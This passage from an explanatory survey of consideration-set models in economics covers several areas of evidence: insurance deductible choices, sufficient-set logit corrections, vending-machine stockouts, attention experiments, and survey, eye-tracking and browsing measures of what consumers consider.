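| All sets of the same size are equally likely | $215 to $217 |
| Each deductible has its own probability of entering | $311 to $316 |

The estimates in the last two rows look much more precise because they rest on assumptions about how sets form, including that sets are unrelated to risk aversion. The data reject the assumption in the second row. Earlier studies that assumed full consideration found risk aversion that many economists thought implausibly high. One estimate from Israeli car insurance implies a payment of $367. The first row shows that much lower risk aversion could explain the American choices, and that a quarter of households might hardly mind risk. But $367 is also within the range, so the study does not establish that risk aversion is low.

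The researchers also concluded, by further assuming that the size of a household's choice set is unrelated to its risk aversion, that only limited choice sets could explain the choices of at least 76% of households. Part of the evidence is how many households chose the $200 deductible. The insurer charged the same amount to lower the deductible by $50, from $250 to $200, as to lower it by $100, from $200 to $100. Suppose each step costs $6 and a household cares only about its average costs. It prefers $200 to $250 if its chance of a claim is above 12%, and prefers $200 to $100 if its chance is below 6%. Both can't be true, so $200 is never its best option. Risk aversion makes almost no difference to this conclusion for the households in the data. Yet more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined, which makes sense if many of them had no better option available.

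The other evidence is that demand sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what full consideration predicts. If households considered every deductible, those facing higher prices and a lower chance of a claim should choose high deductibles more often. When the researchers compared groups of households, they found 61 violations of this rule, or 3% of the comparisons. A stricter rule, which relies more on their model of risk aversion, failed in 15% of comparisons.

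Only 16.7% of households chose a deductible that no level of risk aversion allowed by the model would make the best of the five. The 76% figure therefore depends on the model and is not a count of visible mistakes. Some households may have considered all five deductibles and chosen $200 because they misjudged their chance of an accident or did not compare the prices carefully. The range for risk aversion is sensitive to such noise. When the researchers added random influences on utility with a standard deviation of half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

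### What single crossing adds

In the three-deductible example, each person's ranking of any two deductibles depends on whether her risk aversion is above or below a single cutoff, a property economists call single crossing. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, shows that single crossing and enough variation in prices can together identify the exact distribution of risk aversion under almost any consideration process.

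A market might offer two deductibles, a low one that everyone considers and a high one that an unknown proportion considers. The high deductible has a 20% share at today's prices, and a 60% share among customers for whom the low deductible is so expensive that everyone would prefer the high one. So 60% of people consider the high deductible, and a third of people prefer it at today's prices. If prices never become that extreme and the share only reaches 40%, the analyst learns that twice as many people prefer the high deductible at those prices as at today's, but not what proportion prefers it at either.

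A middle deductible complicates this. When the insurer's prices rise, the high deductible gains people who were almost indifferent between it and the middle one. It also gains people who did not consider the middle one and were almost indifferent between high and low. But if prices are so high that everyone already prefers high to low, only the first group switches. The analyst starts at these prices, where the people switching are the most risk averse, and works towards lower ones. At each step she subtracts the second group, whose size she can work out from the earlier steps and from sales of the low deductible.

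This argument requires that consideration does not depend on price or risk aversion, although this requirement can be relaxed in special cases, such as when consideration changes abruptly at one level of risk aversion. If each deductible's price varies separately, consideration can depend on risk aversion in almost any way, as long as everyone considers at least two options. The analyst observes how many people who are almost indifferent between the high and middle deductibles switch to the high one when the middle one becomes slightly more expensive.

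If these people like the low deductible a little less than the other two, considering it does not affect their choice. If they like it a little more, only those who do not consider it will switch between the other two. If the high deductible gains 1 percentage point in the first case and 0.4 points in the second, then 40% of the people at that level of risk aversion who consider the high and middle deductibles do not consider the low one. Insurance data rarely allow this comparison, because insurers often calculate all of a customer's prices from a single base price.

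The authors also estimated a model on 7,736 households that bought car and home insurance between 2003 and 2007. This time they did specify how sets form, by giving each deductible its own independent probability of being considered. For collision cover, they estimated that every household considered the $1,000 deductible and 92% considered the $500 one, but far fewer considered the others. The model predicts that the $250 deductible would have been the most popular if every household had considered every deductible.

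A household with the estimated average risk aversion would pay $431 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Assuming instead that nearly all households considered every deductible lowers this figure to $300. (The assumption could not cover all households, because the model would then have given the $200 deductible no chance of being chosen.) The estimate falls because so few households chose low deductibles, and households that considered low deductibles but chose higher ones cannot have been very worried about risk.

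This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that people look too risk averse because models assume full consideration. The same kind of model, with an independent probability for each deductible, also gave only $311 to $316 in the larger study. The samples differ, and the larger study required at least three deductibles in every set, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either figure.

The evidence that limited consideration improves the fit is stronger. A mixed logit with full consideration could not reproduce the popularity of the $200 deductible, and a formal test rejected it in favour of the limited-consideration model. A joint model of collision, comprehensive and home deductible choices covered 120 combinations. Its predicted shares were all within 0.38 percentage points of the true ones, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the model has a separate consideration probability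 for each combination. Limited consideration cost households an estimated $50 on average.

### Cancelling out the unknown options

With repeated choices, an analyst who uses logit can sometimes remove the unknown options from the calculation altogether. The idea goes back to a result that McFadden published in 1978, in work on where people choose to live. As Crawford and colleagues explain, an analyst can estimate a logit using only a list D of the options that a person really had, if she adds a correction to each option's utility:

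corrected utility of j = V_j + ln(probability of using list D if the person chose j)

If this probability is the same for every option on the list, the corrections cancel and the analyst can ignore them. Among 100 car owners in the commuter example, 50 drive, 30 take the bus and 20 take the train. Suppose she uses the list "car or bus" for all 30 bus users but only half of the drivers. She will see 30 bus users and 25 drivers and conclude that people prefer the bus, unless she corrects for the missing drivers.

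When the analyst does not know what options a person had, she can use that person's own choices to make a list. Crawford and colleagues call such lists sufficient sets. Suppose a woman buys chocolate bar A one week and bar B the next, and her choice set is the same in both weeks. Both bars must have been in her set both times, so she could have bought them in the other order. Under logit, the probability of the order she chose is

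exp(A1)/S1 × exp(B2)/S2

where A1 is the measured utility of A in week 1, B2 is that of B in week 2, and S1 and S2 are the sums of exp(V) over everything in her set in each week. The probability of the other order is exp(B1)/S1 × exp(A2)/S2. Among people who bought one of each, the proportion who bought A first is therefore

exp(A1 + B2) / (exp(A1 + B2) + exp(B1 + A2))

The only terms that depended on the other bars available to her, S1 and S2, have cancelled. If people like the bars equally and a discount in week 1 raises A's utility by 0.5, 62% will have bought A first. The analyst can calculate the effect of the discount from this figure, but not how much people like A compared with B in general, because both orders contain one of each bar.

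### The mistake in the original sets

Crawford and colleagues originally also proposed larger sets, which would have compared the woman's actual purchases with buying A in both weeks or B in both weeks. All four sequences were open to her, but this comparison breaks McFadden's condition. If she had bought A twice, the analyst would have listed only that sequence, so buying A twice could never have led to the list of all four.

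Suppose the discount effect is still 0.5 and the analyst estimates a constant for each bar. People who bought the same bar twice have only one sequence on their list, so they drop out. Of those who remain, 62% bought A in the discount week and 38% bought it in the other week. If the analyst treats these as ordinary choices between A and B, she concludes that the discount raised A's share from 38% to 62%, which implies an effect of 1.0, twice the true one.

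The 2022 correction requires the sets to be symmetric, meaning that every sequence on a list must lead to that same list. If someone buys A, B, B and then C, the corrected past-purchase method uses only the third purchase and compares B with A.

The original error may not matter much in practice. In the researchers' earlier simulations, with ten choices per person, the incorrect sets showed no sign of performing worse than the valid ones. The main findings of the chocolate study also still held after the correction.

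Another problem is that people's choice sets may change over time. The researchers tested for this in the chocolate data by comparing estimates based on purchases from different periods. For about half of the women, price coefficients based on all past purchases differed significantly at the 1% level from those based on the last 12 months. The 12-month and 11-month estimates differed significantly at that level for only 16%. This suggests that most women still considered the bars they had bought in the past year, but may have stopped considering some older ones. However, the tests could have missed a change between 11 and 12 months because the two lists of past purchases are so similar.

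Guevara pointed out the mistake in 2022 and proposed extra assumptions under which the original sets work, whereas Crawford and colleagues changed the sets. Guevara's 2026 paper also builds lists from past choices. A list based on last year's trips could satisfy McFadden's condition for this year's, because the analyst would use the same list whichever of its routes the traveller took today. However, if she takes a route every day because she loves the view, and the analyst has no data on views, her hidden taste affects both the list and today's choice. An ordinary logit assumes that such hidden influences are independent across trips.

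### Which products the same household buys

Sufficient sets help an analyst estimate tastes, but not how common each choice set is. Aguiar and Kashaev estimate both in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, using at least three choices by each person. Suppose that cereals A, B and C have shares of 25%, 50% and 25% every week. If every household chooses among all three, and each week's choice is independent, 12.5% of households will buy A once and C once over two weeks. If half of households choose only between A and B, and the rest only between B and C, the weekly shares can be the same, but no household will ever buy both A and C.

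The method extends this reasoning to sets that the analyst does not know. It does not require logit, and it allows people's tastes to be related to their sets. But the analyst needs either long purchase histories or a small number of possible sets. Ten cereals can form 1,023 sets, and with three purchases per household the analyst can distinguish at most ten of them.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to American breakfast cereals, using purchases that households scanned roughly every week. They found that choice sets varied considerably and that ignoring this variation biased estimates of how strongly demand responds to price. They also found support for their assumption that there are few different sets.

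The basic method assumes that a household's choices in different weeks are independent once the analyst accounts for its choice set and observed characteristics. A household that sees C every week but always dislikes it will therefore look like one that never considers C. Aguiar and Kashaev extend the method to allow some lasting differences between households besides their choice sets. But many people have firm habits about cereal, so it is hard to rule out that the sets the method finds there partly reflect tastes.

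### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the four approaches. The single-crossing row describes the version that works with one base price.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Choices per person | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set size | A known minimum of two or more; a specified form of utility | One | The exact distribution of tastes; which options people had |
| Single crossing | One taste that varies between people; consideration unrelated to price and taste; a wide range of prices | One | The full distribution of choice sets, unless options enter independently |
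| Sufficient sets | Logit; choice sets that stay the same or grow | Several | Whether people had the options they never chose |
| Panel method | Fixed choice sets; few possible sets or long histories | Three or more | Whether a never-chosen option was missing or always disliked |

The choice of method also depends on the purpose of the estimate. If a chocolate maker wants to know how price affects people who already consider its bar, sufficient sets may be enough. To forecast the effect of telling everyone about the bar, the maker also needs to know how many people currently overlook it, which neither sufficient sets nor a minimum set size can reveal.

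## What do stockouts, new products and withdrawn products reveal?

An analyst can sometimes work out how many people overlook a product from how sales change when a shop adds or removes products. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*, show how much this can reveal in a simple model. As in several earlier models, each option has its own probability of being noticed, whatever else is on sale. The person picks the best option she notices or, if she notices none, takes the default, such as leaving without buying.

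Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but only 30% of shoppers notice A and 80% independently notice B. Everyone who notices A buys it, so B sells only to the 56% of shoppers (0.8 × 0.7) who notice B but not A. B outsells A by nearly two to one, although nobody prefers it.

| Products on sale | Buy A | Buy B | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| B only | – | 80% | 20% |
| A only | 30% | – | 70% |

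Removing A raises B's share, because most of A's buyers had noticed B too, but removing B leaves A's share unchanged, because everyone who noticed A was already buying it. This asymmetry shows that people prefer A, and each product's share when it is on sale alone shows how many people notice it. Because of IIA, a logit fitted to the first row would wrongly predict that A's share rises to 68% without B.

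The analyst doesn't even need to see a product on sale alone. If there is a third product, C, she can use the shares of people who buy nothing:

proportion who notice A = 1 − √(n_AB × n_AC / n_BC)

Here n_AB is the share of shoppers who buy nothing when only A and B are on sale. It equals the chance of missing A times the chance of missing B. The other two shares work the same way, so the chances of missing B and C cancel in the formula. If half of shoppers notice C, then n_AB, n_AC and n_BC are 14%, 35% and 10%, and the formula gives a 30% chance of noticing A.

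A new product is just as informative. Suppose the shop starts with A and B and then adds C, which everyone likes less than A but more than B. A stays at 30%, C gets 35%, B falls from 56% to 28%, and the share buying nothing falls from 14% to 7%. C ranks below A because A's share did not change. B's share halved, so C ranks above B and half of shoppers notice it. The model also requires C to reduce the share of every option ranked below it by the same proportion. If C had halved B's sales but hardly changed the number of people buying nothing, the model would be wrong.

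These conclusions depend on everyone having the same ranking. Manzini and Mariotti note that their model is a special case of random utility, so people who consider everything but differ in their tastes could produce the same shares. The shares in the table would also arise if 24% of people ranked A first, B second and buying nothing last, while 6% wanted only A, 56% wanted only B and 14% wanted neither. Changing the menu can't separate this explanation from inattention unless the analyst has another reason to think that people share a ranking, or the default is something nobody would want.

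### When attention depends on what else is on sale

The model also assumes that removing one product does not change how many people notice another. This could easily be false. If B has a bright display next to A, fewer people may notice A once B is gone. But the analyst has to restrict how attention depends on which products are available, because a model that allows any pattern of attention can fit any data.

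In 2012 Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay showed how to infer some of the preferences of a person who always makes the same choice from the same menu. They assumed only that removing an option she had not noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged. Suppose she picks A from A, B and C, but picks C when B is missing. She must have noticed B, or removing it would not have changed her choice. Since she noticed B and still picked A, she prefers A to B. If she had kept picking A, the analyst could not have told whether she had rejected B or never noticed it.

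Cattaneo and others (2020) applied a similar idea to choices that vary. They assumed that removing an option never makes the remaining consideration sets less likely. If A's share falls from 30% to 25% when B disappears, people must have considered both and picked A in at least 5% of choices. In the table above, however, no share falls when the shop removes a product, so we can't tell from this assumption alone whether people prefer A or B.

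*A random attention and utility model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2022) keeps the assumption but lets people have different tastes. It requires the mix of tastes to be the same whichever options are on offer, which is reasonable if an experimenter assigns the options at random but not if shops choose them to suit their customers.

### Making options harder to understand

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, tested several of these models in an online experiment where 2,135 people made 12,297 choices among gambles, using every possible menu of the options. People had to solve a simple task to understand the gambles, and each person saw the same menu at three levels of difficulty, starting with the hardest. Each menu also included a default that took no effort to understand but was deliberately made worse than the other options.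 People who chose the default had probably not looked properly at the rest, so the experiment largely avoids the problem of the 14% who might simply have wanted nothing.

All the models in the table allow people to have different tastes. A model passes if the data do not reject it.

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consideration | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Independent attention to each option | Passes | Fails | Fails |
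| Logit attention | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Estimated share of people who missed a better option | 24% | 17% | 4% |

In the logit attention model, each consideration set has a fixed weight, and the probability that a person considers it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets that can be formed from the menu. Noticing one option can therefore make a person more or less likely to notice another.

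The full-consideration model passed the test at the hardest level, even though the researchers estimated that nearly a quarter of people missed a better option there. A researcher with data from only that level would have had no warning that her estimates of taste were wrong. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared levels. The full-consideration model could explain the choices only if people's tastes differed between the hard and easy levels, although the same people were choosing from the same menus. The logit attention model could explain all three levels with one set of tastes.

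The failures of independent attention matter because much of the applied work described so far, including Goeree's study of computers, assumes it. But logit attention includes independent attention as a special case, so it was bound to fit at least as well. Practice may also explain some of the fall from 24% to 4%, since the task always got easier as people went on.

### Vending machines that run out

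Shops seldom randomize which products they offer, but products do run out. In *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2008) studied 54 snack machines on the Arizona State University campus that transmitted their sales and stock by radio about every four hours. Most of the 44 snacks were out of stock no more than 2% or 3% of the time, but chocolate doughnuts were out about a fifth of the time.

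An analyst who assumes that the vending machines were always full will underestimate demand for doughnuts, because the sales data leave out people who wanted one after the doughnuts had sold out. She will also overestimate demand for whatever those people bought instead. Dropping the periods when something ran out does not fix this, because doughnuts run out when unusually many people want them, so the periods that remain are the ones with low sales.

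A report every four hours does not show when the last doughnut was sold, so the analyst can't tell which customers could have bought one. Conlon and Mortimer estimated which customers had that option using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard method for missing data. Anupindi, Dada and Gupta (1998) had used it this way for drinks machines in *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution*.

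For example, 100 people pass a vending machine in four hours. It starts with four doughnuts, ends with none, and sells 12 bags of crisps. The analyst first guesses that while there are doughnuts, 10% of people buy one and 10% buy crisps, and that 15% buy crisps afterwards. If so, the doughnuts ran out around the 40th person, and she would expect four bags of crisps to have sold before then (10% of 40) and nine after (15% of 60). She divides the 12 actual sales in the same proportion, giving 3.7 before and 8.3 after. She then re-estimates people's tastes as if she had observed these figures, along with the data from other periods. She uses the new estimates to divide the sales again, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. The full method averages over every moment at which the doughnuts could have run out, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

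The next table compares three treatments of the same data, using a mixed logit in which people differ in how much they like fat, salt and sugar. The last two rows come from a simulation that removes the two best-selling snacks in each of five categories from the machine.

| | Assume machines were full | Drop periods with unknown timing | EM correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted weekly sales of a full machine | 244 | 229 | 250 |
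| Chocolate doughnuts among these | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Lost sales that other snacks recover | 30% | 3% | 25% |
| Weekly profit lost | $36 | $47 | $40 |

The odd-looking 3% follows from IIA. When the researchers dropped the uncertain periods, their model reduced to an ordinary logit, which assumes that customers who can't get their first choice switch to the other options in proportion to those options' shares. About 95% of passers-by buy nothing, so the model predicts that nearly all of these customers will buy nothing too. The 95% depends on an assumed number of passers-by, because nobody counted them.

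The size of the correction also depends on the model. In a version that grouped snacks by category, other products recovered about 35% of the lost sales with or without the correction. But the correction raised the estimated loss of profit on crisps and similar snacks from $2 to $10 a week. Without the correction, this version also implied that people would buy fewer of the remaining pastries if the most popular ones were missing, which is hard to believe.

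These estimates show which products customers switch to when their favourite is missing, but not why. Conlon and Mortimer assume that people consider everything in the machine, but if doughnut buyers rarely switch to muffins, they may dislike muffins or may not have noticed them. Prices in the machines did not change, so we cannot learn from the stockouts how people weigh price.

### Popular products sell out first

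Stockouts are risky evidence about people's tastes because those tastes help cause the stockouts. If a sports event brings a crowd of chocolate lovers to a vending machine, the most popular bar will sell out, and sales of the other bars will be high afterwards. The analyst may conclude that people readily switch between bars, when this crowd would have bought a lot of every bar anyway.

Conlon and Mortimer reply that the firm decides how much to stock but not who takes the last doughnut, which depends on the order in which people arrive. A snack with five units left had about a 20% chance of selling out over three days, compared with 3.6% for a full column of twenty. But the argument works only if the people who arrive before and after a stockout have similar tastes. Conlon and Mortimer assumed that the mix of tastes was the same at every machine and time of day, partly because they had too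 little data to let it vary. They did find that the snacks' relative popularity was very similar across machines and times.

Removing products deliberately is safer than relying on stockouts, which can happen because many customers with similar tastes arrived at once. In later experiments, reported in *Effects of Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer removed best-selling products from vending machines and found that many customers switched to something else.

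### Recommendations on station platforms

*Effectiveness of Product Recommendations Under Time and Crowd Pressures* (Kawaguchi, Uetake and Watanabe, 2020) reports an experiment in Tokyo that changed what vending machines in railway stations recommended, rather than what they stocked. The researchers used an experiment because firms usually recommend products for a reason, such as strong sales. Recommendations raised sales of both the recommended products and the others.

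This second result does not fit the model of A and B, because in that model, if more people notice A, B can only lose customers. The recommendations may have drawn people's attention to the machine as a whole, or made them want a drink, and we can't tell which from sales figures alone.

In *Designing Context-Based Marketing*, Watanabe reports estimates from a consideration-set model of drink vending machines on Tokyo train platforms. In these estimates, time pressure reduced attention and generally increased utility, so a commuter in a hurry may notice fewer drinks but want a drink more. An analyst who used time pressure as a consideration shifter, assuming that it affected only attention, would therefore underestimate how much people overlook when they are rushed.

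### When firms choose what to stock

The English hospital reform changed people's options regardless of their tastes, but a shop manager chooses products to suit local customers, and an algorithm may pick items to suit each user. Availability then depends on tastes. Suppose 20% of shoppers would buy oat milk in half of all towns, and only 5% would in the rest. If shops stock it only in the first group, an analyst can make the same mistake as with the travel agent's luxury hotel and forecast a 20% share in the other towns, which is four times the true figure.

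Withdrawals can mislead in a similar way. If a shop drops a product because its customers have lost interest in it, few of them will need a substitute, and rival products will gain little. If the shop had dropped it a year earlier, many customers might have switched to those rivals.

One remedy is to find something that affects the cost of stocking a product but not how much people like it. For example, oat milk might be so cheap to stock near its warehouse that every shop there sells it, whatever the customers think. Its share there would be 12.5%, the average of the two kinds of town. Far from the warehouse, only shops in the keen towns would stock it, and its share in those shops would be 20%. The difference shows how selective the distant shops are, provided that people near the warehouse have ordinary tastes.

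Often there is no area where every shop stocks the product. The analyst can then estimate how likely each shop was to stock it, given its distance from the warehouse, and see how sales vary with that probability. A shop that stocks oat milk despite a high cost probably has customers who especially want it. By extending the pattern to a probability of 100%, the analyst can estimate sales if every shop stocked it. If the data stop well short of 100%, the estimate depends on the assumed curve, as with the extreme insurance prices discussed earlier.

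Competition makes this harder, because strong local demand does not always make a shop more likely to stock a product. In a town that loves oat milk, a specialist shop may already sell so much of it that the supermarket does not stock it. A correction that treats its absence from the supermarket as a sign of weak demand would then adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. Recent work tries to estimate demand while allowing for firms' decisions about what to sell. Aguirregabiria, Iaria and Sokullu (2023) study the entry and exit of products, and *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment* (2025) deals with China's tobacco industry, where prices are slow to change. A seller that cannot easily raise the price of a popular cigarette has more reason to adjust which brands it stocks.

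## Can consideration be measured directly?

The methods described so far infer what people considered from what they bought. Researchers can also ask people what they considered, track their eyes while they choose, or examine records of the websites they visited, though each of these measures is incomplete.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Options that people say they knew or considered | Options they forgot or rejected at once |
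| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long | Options they ruled out from memory; whether they thought about what they saw |
| Search log | Websites and pages that people opened | Visits to physical shops or on other devices; what people read on each page |

### Asking people what they considered

What people report having considered depends on how the survey asks. *Statistical properties of consideration sets* (Carson and Louviere, 2014) describes a survey that asked car buyers to name up to six other cars they had seriously considered, so anyone who had considered eight had to leave two out. Showing people a list of names helps them remember, but they may also tick names they recognise but did not consider.

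In *Advertising, Consumer Awareness, and Choice* (2017), Honka, Hortaçsu and Vitorino used data on which American banks people knew, considered and chose. Chevalier (2014), in *Discussion of Honka, Hortacsu, and Vitorino*, summarises an earlier version, in which people knew an average of 6.7 of 18 banks and considered 2.2. Honka and her colleagues found that advertising mainly affected which banks people knew, not which they considered or chose. This supports Goeree's assumption that advertising informs people, although her study was about computers.

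Data like these also show where a bank loses potential customers. The first two columns of figures below come from The Financial Brand's *Does Bank Advertising Work?*, and the last column is those two multiplied together.

| Bank | Considered it, among people who knew it | Chose it, among people who considered it | Chose it, among people who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank | 43% | 65% | 28% |
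| Bank of America | 47% | 29% | 14% |
| Capital One | 21% | 50% | 11% |

Half of the people who considered Capital One chose it, compared with fewer than a third for Bank of America. The last column alone would suggest that people liked Bank of America slightly more. We still can't conclude that Capital One would do better if everyone considered both, because the few who considered it may have been unusually keen on it, like the travel agent's clients who saw the luxury hotel.

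Chevalier notes that 52% of people chose the highest interest rate among the banks they considered. This doesn't show a strong preference for high rates, because people considered only 2.2 banks on average and would have got the highest rate at least 45% of the time by choosing at random. She points out that price has several dimensions in banking, and that customers with large and small balances probably want different accounts.

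*Quantifying search and switching costs in the US auto insurance industry* (Honka, 2014) treats the set of insurers each driver considered as the result of a decision about how much to search. If a driver could expect to save $50 by getting another quote but didn't get one, avoiding the effort must have been worth more than $50 to her. Honka estimated search costs of $35 to $170 and an average cost of $40 for switching insurers. She concluded that search costs were the main reason customers stayed with their insurer. These estimates depend on what the model assumes drivers expected to save. If some drivers wrongly believed that all insurers charged about the same, they had little reason to search, and the model would overestimate how much they disliked searching.

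### Watching where people look

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked the eyes of 41 Caltech students as they chose snacks. The students had fasted for three hours and rated how much they wanted to eat each of 70 snacks. Each student then made 75 choices from sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds per choice. At the end, the researchers picked one of each student's choices at random and let the student eat that snack.

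| Snacks on the screen | Average number seen | Chose the best snack they had seen | Would have done so by picking at random from those seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 18% |

When offered 16 snacks, the students looked at only about a third of them, so an analyst who assumed they had seen all 16 would underestimate how strongly they preferred some snacks to others.

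Students liked the snacks they looked at only slightly more than average, which suggests that they could judge a little with their peripheral vision. Position affected where they looked much more. In sets of nine, students chose the middle snack about 60% more often than average. The researchers had placed the snacks at random, so position is a good consideration shifter here.

Students were more likely to stop looking once they had seen a snack they liked, so the number of snacks a student saw depended partly on her preferences.

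### Following shoppers online

*Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) uses browsing records from about 150,000 internet users in 2002 and 2004 to link 15,561 book purchases to the online bookshops each buyer had visited in the previous seven days. In 76% of cases, the buyer had visited only one shop. Counting only visits on the day of the purchase raises this figure to 90%, so the measured consideration set depends on how far back the researchers look.

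The records covered one computer per person, so they could miss searches at work. They also included visits that probably had nothing to do with books. Walmart's website received 9% of the visits but made only 1% of the book sales. Logs like this can't show how far down a page someone read, a problem that search engines try to correct for.

Logs can help show how people search. Someone who visits shops one at a time and stops at the first acceptable price should not return to an earlier shop unless she has tried every shop she knows. But De los Santos and colleagues found that, among purchases where the buyer had visited at least two shops, 35% were from a shop she had returned to, and in 45% of those cases she had not tried all the shops she had used before. Buyers were also no more likely to visit another shop when the first one was expensive. They concluded that people decide in advance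 how many shops to visit. *Simultaneous or Sequential?* (Honka and Chintagunta, 2015) shows that analysts can distinguish the two kinds of search even without knowing the order of visits, because each produces a different pattern of prices in consideration sets.

De los Santos and colleagues then estimated how much a 1% price rise at Amazon would reduce its sales of *The Da Vinci Code*. The estimate was 1.9% when their model accounted for which shops people had actually visited, but only 0.5% when they assumed that everyone had seen every shop's price. As in the earlier one-product example, assuming full consideration made buyers look less sensitive to price than they were. Goeree found that the same assumption made computer buyers look more sensitive to price than they were.

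The size of the error is uncertain. These estimates come from only 173 purchases, and fitting the search model to 602 purchases lowered the 1.9% figure to 1.0%. The result also depends on what buyers knew before they visited a shop. If they had to visit to find out, for example, whether the book was in stock, the figure from the smaller sample rises to 2.9%.

### Using a measured set in a choice model

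The simplest approach is to treat the measured set as the true choice set and fit an ordinary logit. Memory errors can then distort the estimates of taste. Suppose 100 people considered both A and B, and 60 bought A and 40 bought B. Everyone remembers what they bought, but some forget the option they rejected. Those who report only one option give the analyst no information about taste.

| Error in the reports | Bought A and report both | Bought B and report both | Estimated share who prefer A |
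|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half of each group forget the other option | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Half of A's buyers forget B | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 25 more people bought B without considering A but say they considered both | 60 | 65 | 48% |

In the second row, forgetting is equally common in both groups, so it wastes data but does not bias the estimate. This is McFadden's condition for using a shorter list. The third row might describe an obscure brand that people forget after rejecting it, and the fourth a famous brand that they tick because they know the name.

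Carson and Louviere argue that people tend to leave out the options they were least likely to choose. They simulated 200 people choosing from 25 options, and defined each person's reported set as the options whose utility was above a cutoff. The largest effect of any characteristic was −0.85 when they used all 25 options, but only −0.47 when they used reported sets of about four. An option with poor measured characteristics gets into the set only if something the analyst can't see makes up for them, so the measured characteristics seem to matter less among the reported options than they actually do. The other two effects also shrank by roughly half, so the ratios between the effects changed less than the effects themselves.

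Even accurate reports of which options people considered can mislead. Carson and Louviere describe a shopper who rules out everything above a certain price. The remaining prices may be so similar that price appears to have little effect on her choice, even though it was the main reason she rejected most of the options.

An analyst can instead treat the report as a noisy signal of the true set. This adds one term to Manski's formula:

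P(report R and choose j) = sum of Q(C) × P(j | C) × P(R | C, j), over every set C that contains j

The last term is the probability that someone who considered C and chose j would report R. If the analyst in the third row of the table knew that A's buyers forget B half the time, she would count their 30 reports as 60 and get the right answer. But she needs evidence about how often people forget, such as browsing records for some of the same buyers. Without it, she can't distinguish A's buyers who forgot B from those who never considered it.

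An analyst can also use a survey only to predict how likely people are to consider each option, then put those predictions into a two-stage model. The Pisa study used people's answers about access to bicycles and cars in this way. Random mistakes in individual answers matter less here because they tend to cancel out, but a general tendency to forget options can make the estimates badly wrong. In the one-product example, half of shoppers considered A, 36.6% bought it, and its utility was 1. If only 40% report considering it, the analyst concludes that 91% of those who considered A bought it and estimates its utility at 2.4.

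### Is reported consideration just another sign of preference?

In *What is the role of consideration sets in choice modeling?*, Horowitz and Louviere (1995) made the more basic objection that people's reports of what they considered may be just another expression of what they like. Suppose a woman scores ten cars and says she considered the three that scored above 7. Her consideration set did not limit her choice, because she would have picked the same car from all ten. The full-consideration model is correct in this case, and treating the three cars as her choice set would introduce the bias that Carson and Louviere found.

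Her answer is still useful. If the same tastes determine what she considers and what she chooses, she prefers each of the three cars to each of the other seven. That gives the analyst 21 comparisons, while her final choice alone gives nine. Carson and Louviere report that Horowitz and Louviere showed this method gives consistent estimates of taste. The method avoids the bias from forgotten options because it also uses the cars outside the set.

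Analysts can test whether the same tastes drive both consideration and choice. If they do, the characteristics that make people consider an option should also make them choose it, with the same relative importance. In an earlier version of the bank study, Vitorino, Hortaçsu and Honka (2014) found that advertising and income mattered for which banks people knew, while interest rates and their current bank mattered for which one they chose. This suggests that awareness does not just reflect preference, but it does not settle whether preference alone determines which of the known banks people consider.

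The snack experiment is stronger evidence against the objection, since students looked at snacks almost regardless of how much they liked them. But the students had only three seconds to choose among pictures that a researcher had arranged at random. Someone who spends weeks choosing a car has much more opportunity to look for cars she expects to like.

### Is looking at an option the same as considering it?

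People can look at something without considering it, or forget it before they choose. In the snack experiment, students chose the best snack they had seen 83% of the time if it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time if they had looked at four others since. People can also consider an option without looking at it, as when a regular customer who knows what a shop sells rejects most of it from memory.

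One reply is that looking is clearly related to choice, since the students picked the best snack they had seen far more often than chance would predict. In *The Attentional Drift-Diffusion Model Extends to Simple Purchasing Decisions*, Krajbich, Lu and colleagues (2012) found that a model in which visual attention guides the decision described people's choices, response times and eye movements reasonably well when they decided whether to buy a product at a given price. But if looking at a product makes people more inclined to buy it, an eye-catching display would fail as a consideration shifter.

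*Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement* (Yang, Toubia and De Jong, 2015) models each look as a decision about what information to gather. If people look where they expect to learn something useful, their eye movements reveal something about their tastes even before they choose. The method works only if people look strategically, which the students in the snack experiment did not appear to do, perhaps because they had so little time.

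Analysts who are unsure which looks count as consideration can check how much the definition affects their results. For example, they could estimate tastes using every product page a shopper opened, and again using only pages she kept open for at least 30 seconds. If the estimates are similar, the definition matters little. If they differ, the longer visits are not necessarily the better measure of consideration, because people may spend more time on products they already like.

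## Why do people stay in the same health plan?

Premiums and coverage change every year, but most members keep the same health plan. Economists call this inertia. Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Part D, a US programme that has subsidised private prescription-drug insurance since 2006, mainly for people over 65. Members can change plans each November, and those who do nothing usually keep the plan they have. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied 79,286 members in 2008 and 2009. Only 11% were in the plan that would have cost them least, yet 93.7% kept their plan from the year before.

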